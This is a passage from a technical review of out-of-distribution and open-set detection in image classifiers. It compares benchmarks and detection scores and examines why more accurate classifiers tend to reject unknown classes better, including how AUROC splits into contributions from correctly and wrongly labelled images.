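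They removed all the known classes and everything directly above or below them in the WordNet tree. They also removed every kind of organism, because the tree is unreliable there. For example, it doesn't place "herbivore" above "cattle". They then removed classes that would count as known if the known labels were read more broadly, like the poodle in the labrador and shorthair example. Finally, they spent 20 hours picking out classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. This excluded the viola, which looks like a violin unless the two are side by side. They spent six more hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

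They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROC. The table compares some of them on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, a fairly clean set from a different source.

| Score (average AUROC, %) | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit score (MLS) | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM, which combines logits and features | 88.9 | 79.8 |
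| ASH, which removes most late activations | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Largest cosine similarity to a class | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 |

The best score beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. The advantage of MLS shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.7. The two sets also differ in their classes, so the comparison doesn't prove that differences in style caused the smaller gains.

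Yang and colleagues also tested sensitivity to style more directly. When they used artistic renditions of known classes as the "known" images and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown ones, the AUROC was 48.0% for MSP, 40.4% for MLS and 35.9% for ViM. All three are below 50%, which means that artistic renditions of known classes tended to score as less familiar than photographs of new classes. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. But the photograph's ViM score, which had been higher than those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, was now higher than only 61.6% of them.

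The detectors were also run on five networks with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so the detectors should score 50% on every test. Instead, they flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and treated noisy ones as familiar. They stayed near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, so that set at least has no obvious difference in appearance that an untrained network can pick up.

This control limits what ImageNet-OOD covers. It contains no organisms, so it has no unknown birds, dogs or fish, and hand selection removed classes that look too much like known ones. It tests whether a model rejects clearly different objects in familiar-looking photographs, which is easier than noticing a new bird species after training on 100 others.

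Detectors that learn from examples of unknown images depend even more on the source of those images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear rule to the features of 11 ImageNet networks to separate known images from unknown ones, using five sets that included SSB-Hard and NINCO. The rule's average AUROC was 98.9% when it was trained on half of a set and tested on the other half. The AUROC was 91.7% when it was trained on four sets and tested on the fifth.

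The drop was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100, from 94.5% to 74.7%. A formula that Lee and Kang fitted without any unknown images reached 80.8% for these networks, so learning from the wrong unknowns made rejection worse. Most of the apparent gain had come from recognising which dataset an image belonged to. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not inflate results in this way.

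A detector that is sensitive to appearance may still fail to reject very strange images. The CIFAR-100 network that Vaze and colleagues trained rejected random noise less well than CIFAR-10 photographs. The same was true of a stronger network from other researchers (AUROCs of 78.9% for noise and 83.2% for CIFAR-10) and of the specialised ARPL+CS (67.6% and 73.0%), so the result wasn't specific to one training run. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw similar failures with plain black images, which a broken camera might produce. On a ConvNeXt trained only on the known classes, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image, while MSP rejected them all.

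### Unknown species at seven distances

Lang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by taking all images from one source and varying only how closely the unknown classes are related to the known ones. They used iNat2021, which has 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from one citizen-science site. The known classes are 745 bird species in one test and 1,501 insect species in another. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, so the networks could not have seen the unknown species in pretraining.

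Their scale counts the steps up the tree of life from an unknown species to the nearest ancestor it shares with a known one. An unknown bird at one step belongs to the same genus as a known bird. Unknowns at four steps are still birds, those at five and six are other animals, and those at seven are plants and fungi.

Rejection was worst for the closest relatives. For unknowns one step away, networks with an accuracy of 67.4% on the known birds had an AUROC of 68.0%, and networks with an accuracy of 82.9% on the known insects had an AUROC of 75.3%. Rejection generally improved as the unknowns became more distant, except that plants and fungi were harder to reject than the more distant animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants were already familiar from the backgrounds of bird and insect photographs. If so, this is the incidental contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues describe,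 but in the training images. MLS was the best score up to six steps, but at seven, the disagreement between several networks worked better.

Part of the study supports the link between accuracy and rejection. Networks trained on species labels were more accurate at identifying a bird's genus, family or order than networks trained directly on those broader labels, and they were also better at rejecting birds from new groups.

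The link weakened when Lang and colleagues changed how the networks represent relatedness. They added outputs that predict an image's genus, family and so on. One network learned these labels in the usual way, which encourages it to place related species close together. For the other, they reversed the training signal from these outputs, so the network learned features that identify a species but reveal little about its wider group. The table shows results for single networks at one step, averaged over five training runs.

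| Training | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AUROC | Insects, accuracy | Insects, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4 | 68.0 | 82.9 | 75.3 |
| Encourages grouping | 66.6 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| Discourages grouping | 67.6 | 69.9 | 82.7 | 76.6 |

Both changes improved rejection by one to two points and left accuracy about the same or slightly lower. When Lang and colleagues strengthened the reversed signal on the birds, rejection kept improving while accuracy fell, until the signal was so strong that rejection dropped too. They see this as contradicting Vaze and colleagues. Rejection of close relatives can therefore improve while accuracy gets worse, but the gain is small, and discouraging grouping made rejection of more distant species worse.

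### Scores in 2026

The highest scores on SSB-Hard and NINCO in recent work come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with 21 post-hoc detectors. The paper reports the best detector for each set, which slightly overstates the performance a user could expect, because a user wouldn't know in advance which detector to pick.

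| Test set | AUROC (%) | False acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSB, Easy | 92.1 | 30.0 |
| SSB, Hard | 92.7 | 33.1 |
| NINCO | 96.7 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 96.2 | 18.8 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 84.2 | 65.0 |

A system with an AUROC of 92.7% can still accept many unknown images. If a user sets the threshold to accept 95% of known images and then feeds in 1,000 known photographs and 1,000 unknown ones from SSB-Hard, the system accepts 950 of the known photographs and 331 of the unknown ones. On NINCO, it accepts 169 of the unknown ones.

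EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K labels before its final training on the 1,000 known classes, so, like the vision transformer in the 2021 comparison, it had already learned to label the SSB's unknown classes. NINCO takes only one of its 64 classes directly from ImageNet-21K, though others, such as the fur seal, have a counterpart there.

The audit gives another reason to distrust the 92.7%. A detector that rejected only the truly unknown images would score 79.2%. Even if EVA02-L ranked the clean images perfectly, it would have to score the contaminated ones below ordinary known images about 82% of the time to reach 92.7%. A plausible explanation is that it learned ImageNet-21K's own divisions, in which a rainbow lorikeet has a different label from a lorikeet. EVA02-L also scores nearly the same on the Easy and Hard sets, whereas the ResNet50 of Vaze and colleagues scored 5.9 points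 lower on the Hard set.

Scores are much lower for a network that probably hadn't trained on the unknown classes. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports an AUROC of 72.9% on SSB-Hard for an ImageNet network with MLS, and a false acceptance rate of 85.6%. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95%. MSP did better, with an AUROC of 75.5% and a false acceptance rate of 76.8%. The best combination added the paper's proposed signal to a score based on the spread of the predicted probabilities. It reached an AUROC of 81.3% on SSB-Hard and 88.6% on NINCO, but still accepted 62.6% and 42.7% of the unknown images. The network's NINCO results with MSP and MLS (81.1% and 76.4%) nearly match those that Bitterwolf and colleagues found for a ConvNeXt trained only on the known classes (81.1% and 76.2%), which suggests that it hadn't trained on the unknown ones either.

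Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1K, the last row of the table, from ImageNet's own validation images. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 of these images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators re-examined the 2,597 using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the known classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". They found that another 962 showed a known class, and even with these aids they couldn't settle the remaining 980.

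The known and unknown images in this set come from the same collection, so a detector can't rely on differences in source. But the selection also makes the test hard, because people had already mistaken every unknown image for a known class, and more than half of these images show a close relative of the class on the original label. The 65% false acceptance rate therefore reflects difficult lookalikes as well as the absence of stylistic clues.

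Accuracy still predicted rejection on these images. Across the study's eight supervised networks, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and the best AUROC is 0.89, or 0.83 without the least accurate network, a ResNet50. The sample is small, and the ResNet50 was the only network with no pretraining beyond the 1,000 known classes, so the correlation can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of broader training data.

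## Why would a better classifier be better at noticing unknown classes?

Ordinary training never rewards a classifier for rejecting an image, because every training image belongs to a known class. Yet more accurate classifiers usually reject unknown classes better, even on test sets checked by hand. Vaze and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that accurate classifiers give more trustworthy probabilities, and the other is that training lengthens the feature vectors of easily recognised images but leaves those of uncertain images short. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed instead that a classifier's score drops when the features it has learned are missing from an image, so better features improve rejection. Mistakes on known classes also lower a classifier's AUROC, which may explain part of the link.

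### Trustworthy probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the photographs that a calibrated bird classifier labels with 80% confidence, 80% have the correct label. With $\hat y$ for the predicted label, $y$ for the true one and $\hat p$ for the confidence:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Vaze and colleagues start from cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest average loss. Suppose 70% of photographs with a certain blurry look show a song sparrow and 30% show a swamp sparrow. A network that gives the song sparrow a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 at 90% and 0.69 at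 50%. With unlimited training data, the network with the lowest possible loss would therefore be perfectly calibrated.

Real training data is limited, so Vaze and colleagues also assume that a classifier with fewer test errors is closer to the minimum it would reach with unlimited data, and so better calibrated. They then treat low confidence as a sign of an unknown class. If all of this holds, the more accurate classifier should be better at rejecting unknown classes.

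Classifiers with fewer test errors are not reliably better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the probabilities of modern networks had become less reliable even as their classification errors fell. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) measured the expected calibration error of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A group with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 10 points. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were both very accurate and among the best calibrated, so the 2017 trend had not continued across all designs.

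Within almost every family, however, the bigger networks were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. This counts against the argument, because Vaze and colleagues found their tightest correlations among ResNets of different sizes. If calibration explained the link, the bigger ResNets should have been no better at rejection, or slightly worse.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas, 2022) helps to show when the assumption is reasonable. It splits calibration error into the error on the training images and the increase from training to test images. Networks were typically calibrated on their training images, and the increase was no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test error. More data, heavier augmentation and smaller networks all narrow that gap. Accuracy gained from data or augmentation should therefore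 come with better calibration, but this need not hold for accuracy gained by using a larger network.

Much of the usual calibration error also doesn't affect rejection by the maximum logit score (MLS). Minderer and colleagues note that a large part of this error typically comes from networks being too confident or too cautious on average. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by the same constant. The division doesn't change the order in which MLS ranks the images, so it can improve a network's calibration without changing its AUROC.

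The weakest step is the one from low confidence to unknown classes. Calibration is defined only for images from known classes, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on its 100 bird species and still give 99% confidence to every photograph of a 101st. Minderer and colleagues did find that more accurate networks were better calibrated on unusual images, such as drawings and blurred photographs, but those images all showed known classes.

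No theorem could fill this gap without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, without such assumptions, no detector can guarantee better results than chance. Intuitively, for any score, one can imagine a set of unknown images made up of exactly those that get high scores.

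The calibration argument thus also has to assume that unknown images look ambiguous to the network. This is plausible for a new bird that slightly resembles several known species, but it fails for one that closely resembles a single known species. In that case, which Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap", the network confidently mistakes the new class for the known one.

### Longer features for recognised images

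The other explanation from Vaze and colleagues concerns the feature norm, and it also starts from cross-entropy. Let $f$ be an image's feature vector, $w_j$ the final-layer weights of class $j$, and $c$ the correct class. Without the offsets, which they removed for this analysis, the loss for one image is

$$L = -\,w_c \cdot f + \log \sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot f}$$

Stretching $f$ by some factor multiplies every logit by that factor. The table shows how this changes the loss on two images in a three-class network. One has logits (10, 6, 6) and belongs to the first class, so the network labels it correctly. The other has logits (8, 6, 4) and belongs to the second class, so the network mislabels it.

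| Length of $f$, relative to the original | Loss, correctly labelled image | Loss, wrongly labelled image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 4.02 |

A longer feature vector widens the lead of whichever class is ahead. If that class is correct, the loss falls towards zero as the vector grows. If it is wrong and the vector's direction stays the same, the loss is lowest at length zero, where the network gives each class a probability of one third. Training therefore lengthens the features of images that the network gets right and keeps the features of uncertain images short.

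Vaze and colleagues checked this with their small VGG32 network on CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unknown. They trained one version with the usual 128 features and another with only two, so they could plot each image as a point on a plane. All the images had feature vectors of similar length at the start of training, but those of the known classes grew much longer than those of the unknown ones. In the two-dimensional plots, the known classes spread outwards from the centre.

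The version with 128 features is the more informative test. With two features and six classes, the weight vectors point in many directions around the plane, so the only way to lower all the wrong logits of an uncertain image is to shorten its feature vector. With 128 features, a long vector could still have logits of zero if it were perpendicular to all six weight vectors, but the unknown images had short feature vectors there too.

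Vaze and colleagues also plotted the AUROC of the 128-feature network throughout training, using the maximum softmax probability (MSP), MLS and the feature norm alone as scores. MSP was noticeably worse than MLS. The norm did remarkably well, although it contains no information about which class an image resembles.

The derivation still doesn't apply directly to unknown classes, because training includes no images from them. Vaze and colleagues assume that a network responds to an image from a new class as it does to a known-class image it is uncertain about. The calibration argument needed the same assumption, but about confidence rather than feature length.

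van den Bergh and colleagues worked out how long features must be to guarantee a given confidence. With $K$ known classes and an angle $\alpha_j$ between the features and the weights of class $j$, the probability of class $c$ is above $1-\epsilon$ whenever

$$\lVert f \rVert > \frac{\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} + \log(K-1)}{\lVert w_c \rVert \cos\alpha_c - \max_{j \ne c} \lVert w_j \rVert \cos\alpha_j}$$

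The numerator is the lead over the next-highest logit that guarantees this confidence. For 95% confidence, it is 5.1 with 10 classes and 9.9 with 1,000. The denominator is the lead gained per unit of feature length, which tends to be small because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps the weight vectors short. A network can therefore become more confident either by lengthening its features or by aligning them more closely with the right class's weights.

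Their experiments also suggest that short features don't always mean uncertainty. Their classifier with an additional output for extra images learned to recognise those images with high confidence, but still gave them shorter features than images from the known classes.

### What softmax discards

Vaze and colleagues proposed MLS because softmax removes much of the information about length. Images with the logits (10, 6, 6) and (5, 1, 1), for example, both have

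$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-4}} = 0.965$$

but their MLS values are 10 and 5.

Softmax still retains some information about length. Halving the features of the first image would give the logits (5, 3, 3) and lower its MSP to 0.787. The second image has the same MSP as the first only because each of its logits is lower by 5.

In trained networks such uniform shifts can be very small. Dietterich and Guyer found that, for each feature, the weights across all classes added up to almost exactly zero, which keeps the sum of an image's logits near zero as well. MSP and MLS can still disagree for another reason. If one image has the logits (6, 5, −11) and another has (4, −2, −2), the second has the higher MSP, at 99.5% against 73%, but the first has the higher MLS, at 6 against 4. The first might be a dog that resembles two known breeds. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit in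 2019 to address this problem. When many classes overlap, an ordinary known image has its probability split among similar classes, so its MSP is low.

### Networks where the norm fails

The norm gives a much weaker signal in other networks. Each logit is the product of the feature norm, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the feature and weight vectors. After training, the weight vectors are almost equally long, so MLS is roughly proportional to the norm times the largest cosine. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the norm and the cosine as separate scores on a small residual network trained on CIFAR-100, with six other image collections as the unknowns. The average AUROC was 81.8% for the cosine, 56.9% for the norm and 81.0% for MLS, so including the norm made detection slightly worse.

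Zhang and Xiang then replaced the final layer with one that uses only the angle, so that longer features could no longer lower the loss. The norm's AUROC rose from 56.9% to 76.4%, which is evidence against the idea that the norm is useful because of cross-entropy's pressure on feature length. They suggest that an ordinary final layer allows the network to reduce its loss by further lengthening the features of easy images while neglecting hard ones. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) reached a similar conclusion by normalising features to a fixed length during training, so that cross-entropy no longer constrained the original norm. They obtained competitive out-of-distribution detection with a ResNet18 after only 60 epochs.

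Newer architectures can even reverse the relation. *CADRef* (2025) compares seven ImageNet networks, with OpenImage-O as the unknown images.

| Network (AUROC, %) | Feature norm alone | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| RegNet | 57.0 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet | 55.4 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| ViT | 14.3 | 84.8 | 81.5 |
| Swin | 9.9 | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 8.9 | 83.4 | 74.1 |
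| MaxViT | 16.4 | 86.3 | 83.0 |

An AUROC of 8.9% means that the unknown images nearly always had longer features than the known ones, so a rule that accepted short features would score 91.1%. MLS beats MSP on all three networks where the known images have longer features, and loses on all four where they have shorter ones. These results support Vaze and colleagues' explanation of why MLS and MSP differ, but contradict their general claim that stronger cross-entropy classifiers put known images further from the origin. Several of the newer designs rescale the features just before the final layer, which probably prevents the network from lengthening them freely, as the derivation assumes it can.

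Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) conclude in *COSTARR* that unknown classes have neither consistently longer nor consistently shorter features than known classes. They point out that some known classes in the two-dimensional plots of Vaze and colleagues have shorter features than the unknown images. They also test PostMax, which divides the largest logit by the feature norm, so for the same logit, an image with a longer feature vector is more likely to be rejected as unknown. On a large ConvNeXt with plant photographs as the unknowns, PostMax had an open-set classification rate (OSCR) of 80.0%, compared with 72.9% for MLS.

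### Missing features

Dietterich and Guyer argue that many entries in the feature vector rise when some pattern, such as fur or a wheel, is present in the image, and that the weights of a class add up the patterns typical of it. An object from an unknown class shows fewer of these patterns, so fewer entries rise and every logit is lower. On this view, the score reflects how much the network finds of the features it learned in training, so it can be low without the network having detected anything new.

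Their CIFAR-10 network fits this description. Images of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for images of unknown classes. A vector with fewer active entries is shorter, so the hypothesis could also explain the norm gap without relying on uncertainty.

A low count could also come from backgrounds. To find out which features respond to the object itself, they trained a classifier on eight classes of the PASCAL dataset, such as aeroplane, bird and dog, and treated seven others, such as bus, cat and sofa, as unknown. The dataset marks the outline of every object, so they could blur the object in each known image, leave the rest untouched, and record which activations changed. If blurring lowered an activation, the feature had responded to something in the object.

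They then measured how much each type of feature contributed to the drop in the largest logit. For the lowest-scoring unknown image, they compared the feature contributions with those of an average known image of the predicted class. Features that normally respond to the object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 of the 7.5 points lost. Features that normally stay low when the object is present, and lower the logit when they rise, accounted for another 1.1. The remaining types, which would include direct evidence against the class, together contributed less than 0.2. Across all 857 unknown images, the missing object features explained almost all the variation in the score. In the highest-scoring unknown images, the object features were even more active than in an average known image, which is why the classifier accepted them.

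Dietterich and Guyer also derived and tested predictions, including that MLS should beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance over all features, whether or not they matter to the class. On the CIFAR-10 test, MLS reached 88.3% and Mahalanobis 59.7%, and MLS also won on the other four tests. This result depends on the network, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best result on NINCO with the Mahalanobis distance, using a vision transformer with broader pretraining.

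Another prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look unknown. As predicted, the AUROC fell when the PASCAL objects were blurred, from 67.1% to 54.0%, though the classifier was poor at rejection even on sharp images. Blurring would probably lower MSP too, since it also makes a classifier uncertain, so the test doesn't isolate familiarity as the cause.

Training on additional labelled classes should improve rejection, because the network learns more features. One experiment tested this on CIFAR-100, with 10 classes as known, 10 as unknown and the other 80 as extra training classes. AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%, with the outputs for the 80 extra classes ignored in scoring. Many features also became more specialised. With ordinary training, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known images, while with the extra classes a few were active on 2% or less.

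The extra classes didn't make the network detect novelty in a stronger sense. Unknown images still activated fewer features than known ones, and the Mahalanobis method reached only 58.8% on the same network. Dietterich and Guyer compare this limit to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens that saw only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens were later virtually blind to lines in the other direction.

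### Familiar and new things in one image

A score that depends on finding familiar features should fail when an image contains both a familiar object and an unknown one. The familiar object produces all the activations its class needs, so that class's logit is high whatever else is in the image. The audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues includes such a case, a flying fox photographed with oranges. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

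That remedy doesn't help when an object has both familiar and new features, such as a bird with all the markings of a known species and a crest that no known species has. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that anomaly detection methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novel features the pretrained network represents poorly.

Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the final layer. To tell 1,000 classes apart, this layer gives most features a weight near zero for each class, which they call attenuation. If an unknown image activates the features of a known class along with many that the class never shows, the near-zero weights remove the extra features and the logit stays high. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for 40 known photographs and 8.14 for unknown photographs that the network confused with them.

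The COSTARR score therefore compares an image with the average training image of the predicted class, both before and after the weights act on the features, and multiplies the result by the rescaled logit. For the same photographs, the score averaged 0.65 for the known ones and 0.37 for the unknown ones. The table shows OSCR on NINCO for the full score, versions without some of its parts, and MLS. Hiera-H is a large vision transformer.

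| Score (OSCR, %) | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| MLS | 62.5 | 70.6 |
| Similarity after weighting only | 36.5 | 80.7 |
| Similarity before weighting only | 68.1 | 80.9 |
| Both similarities, without the logit | 69.0 | 80.9 |
| Full COSTARR | 69.9 | 81.2 |

The ResNet-50 results fit the explanation, since the features do far better before weighting than after it. Some of that difference may come from labelling mistakes, because the reduced versions also choose the label by similarity. The explanation accounts for less of the result on Hiera-H, where the weighted features alone score 80.7%, ten points above MLS, even though a logit is the sum of those features plus an offset. Most of the useful information on that network therefore survives the weighting and is lost when the network adds the weighted features up.

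These results limit the familiarity hypothesis to MLS, the score it was meant to explain. MLS may respond mainly to missing features, but the feature vector can also contain an unusual combination of learned features that a better score can use.

### Raising accuracy in different ways

All three explanations predict that a better classifier will reject better, so a correlation between accuracy and rejection isn't evidence for one over the others. But they differ in what they predict when accuracy rises for different reasons. The table lists what each explanation implies for rejection and what the experiments in earlier sections found.

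| Source of the higher accuracy | Calibration | Feature norm | Familiarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data or stronger augmentation | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| A larger network of the same family | Slightly worse | Better | Better if it learns more features | Better among ResNets |
| Longer training | Slightly worse | Better | Better if it learns more features | Better on TinyImageNet |
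| An easier set of known classes | Better | Better | Little change | Small change |

The calibration entries for size and training time come from trends that Minderer and colleagues measured, and both trends are the opposite of what the calibration account needs. The norm account fits better here, but it depends on an architecture that lets feature norms grow and a training recipe that doesn't shrink the logits.

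The row for the easier set of known classes is the most informative. Twenty very different classes are easy to tell apart, so accuracy rises without the network having to learn finer features. On TinyImageNet, changing the known classes changed AUROC only about half as much as the trend across training recipes would imply. This is roughly what we would expect if rejection depended more on the features a network has learned than on how often it picks the right label.

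Pretraining on more classes also seems to help rejection through the features it adds, not through better calibrated probabilities. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, but a smaller BiT model's calibration error after temperature scaling barely changed (1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points). In the NINCO tests, a BiT network pretrained on the 12.8 million images rejected unknown classes better than a more accurate EfficientNetV2 without that pretraining.

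## How much of the link comes from confusing mistakes with unknown classes?

Part of the link between accuracy and rejection arises because AUROC compares unknown classes with all images of known classes, including those the classifier labels wrongly. Classifiers tend to give these mislabelled images low scores, often no higher than those of unknown classes. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, so its AUROC rises even if it is no better at telling unknown classes from the known images it labels correctly. Published figures from two experiments suggest that this effect produced roughly 40% to 70% of the gain in AUROC that came with better training.

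### Splitting AUROC into two parts

Each pair of images that counts towards AUROC contains one known image, which the classifier labels either correctly or wrongly. If $a$ is the closed-set accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \times A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \times A_{\text{mistake}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the chance that a correctly labelled known image scores higher than an unknown image, and $A_{\text{mistake}}$ is the same chance for a mislabelled known image. The equation holds for every classifier and every score.

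In the earlier AUROC example of five bird photographs, the known birds scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the unknown ones scored 0.5 and 0.3, and the classifier mislabelled the bird at 0.8. The two correctly labelled birds score higher than the unknown ones in three of four comparisons, so $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 75%. The mislabelled bird scores higher than both unknown ones, so $A_{\text{mistake}}$ is 100%. The AUROC is 2/3 × 75% + 1/3 × 100% = 83%, as before. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) is 2/3 × 75% = 50%, because a mistake adds nothing to OSCR whatever its score. Anyone who knows a classifier's accuracy, AUROC and OSCR can therefore work out both $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{mistake}}$.

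Now suppose that $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 0.93 and $A_{\text{mistake}}$ is 0.50, which is guessing. With an accuracy of 60%, the AUROC is

$$0.60 \times 0.93 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.758$$

With an accuracy of 95%, it is

$$0.95 \times 0.93 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.909$$

The AUROC has risen by 15 points, although the detector is no better at separating either correctly labelled images or mistakes from unknown images. If every classifier had these same two separation scores, AUROC would rise linearly with accuracy, by 0.43 points for each point of accuracy. This is close to the half a point gained per point of accuracy in the earlier training steps on TinyImageNet.

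The gain is still useful because the system would turn away fewer known birds. In this example, 35 of every 100 known images change from mistakes to correct answers, and their chance of scoring higher than an unknown image rises from 50% to 93%. But the scores of the unknown birds need not have changed, so the higher AUROC would not be evidence that the classifier had learned anything about novelty.

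Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, measured both values on a real network. They trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, took TinyImageNet as the unknown images and used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. The accuracy was 73.28%, $A_{\text{correct}}$ was 84.69% and $A_{\text{mistake}}$ was 50.64%:

$$0.7328 \times 84.69 + 0.2672 \times 50.64 = 75.59$$

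This matches the reported overall AUROC. MSP could not separate the network's mistakes from unknown images, and excluding the mistakes would have raised the AUROC by nine points.

### 396 classifiers trained on clean and wrong labels

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested how common this confusion is. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 with either its 100 classes or 20 broader ones, and on Clothing1M, a collection of product photographs from shopping websites. They used clean labels, labels with real errors from careless annotators or automatic tagging, and labels with artificial errors at the same rates, which ranged from 9% to 40% depending on the dataset.

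That gave 22 sets of training labels, while the test labels were always clean. For each set they trained a ResNet18, an MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer three times each and saved every network at two points in training, for a total of 396 classifiers. They ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each classifier and took the median AUROC over seven collections of unknown images, including digits, satellite pictures and food.

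Wrong training labels lower accuracy without changing the images, and they also made rejection worse. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than five points.

The strength of the link between accuracy and AUROC depended on the detector. In the supplement to *A noisy elephant in the room*, the Spearman correlation was highest for MSP, and the maximum logit score (MLS) ranked sixth of the 20 detectors. The correlation was lowest for three detectors that don't rely on the classifier's output probabilities: a Mahalanobis distance that combines every layer of the network, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and GRAM. Vaze et al. and Galil et al. had measured the link mainly with MSP and MLS, which probably made the link look more general than it is.

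Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting AUROC into two parts, $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{mistake}}$. Detectors whose AUROC falls predictably as accuracy falls have a high $A_{\text{correct}}$ and a low $A_{\text{mistake}}$. On an easy dataset there are few mistakes, so the low $A_{\text{mistake}}$ hardly matters, but it lowers AUROC more as mistakes become more common. For MSP, the median $A_{\text{mistake}}$ across all classifiers was about 50%, regardless of their accuracy. For every detector, the correlation between $A_{\text{mistake}}$ and accuracy was below 0.2. The median $A_{\text{mistake}}$ was at least 60% for GRAM, ViM and the two Mahalanobis methods, and at most 55% for the other sixteen detectors.

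These four detectors also performed best overall with wrong training labels. The table gives the AUROC of some detectors on the best network for each case.

| Detector (AUROC, %) | CIFAR-100, clean labels | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean labels | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.9 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| MLS | 81.5 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
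| Mahalanobis distance | 80.1 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 84.9 | 77.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| GRAM | 82.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

On Clothing1M, MSP and MLS lost more than ten points with the wrong labels, while the distance-based detectors lost at most two. On CIFAR-100, every detector lost at least five points, so measuring distances does not fully protect a detector from wrong labels.

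The difference probably arises because a distance to the training images depends mostly on what the image looks like, whereas MSP depends on how sure the classifier is of its label. Consistent with this, Cen and colleagues found that in their own networks the features of mistakes resembled those of correctly labelled images more than those of unknown images, although the MSP scores of mistakes resembled those of unknown images. The features therefore contained information for separating mistakes from unknown images that was lost in the MSP score.

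The distance-based results come from the best network in each case, though. GRAM and the all-layer Mahalanobis distance worked well only on the ResNet18 and often scored below 50% on the other two architectures. Most of the unknown images were also very different from clothes or everyday objects, which makes distances more useful than they would be for detecting a new bird species.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the bird and aircraft classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), adding random wrong labels to the training data. The AUROC fell when more labels were wrong and when the unknown classes were more similar to the known ones, and all 20 detectors were poor at separating mistakes on known classes from unknown classes. The networks' ImageNet pretraining data probably included some of the unknown classes, but this is unlikely to explain the poor results,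 because such exposure has usually made unknown classes easier to reject.

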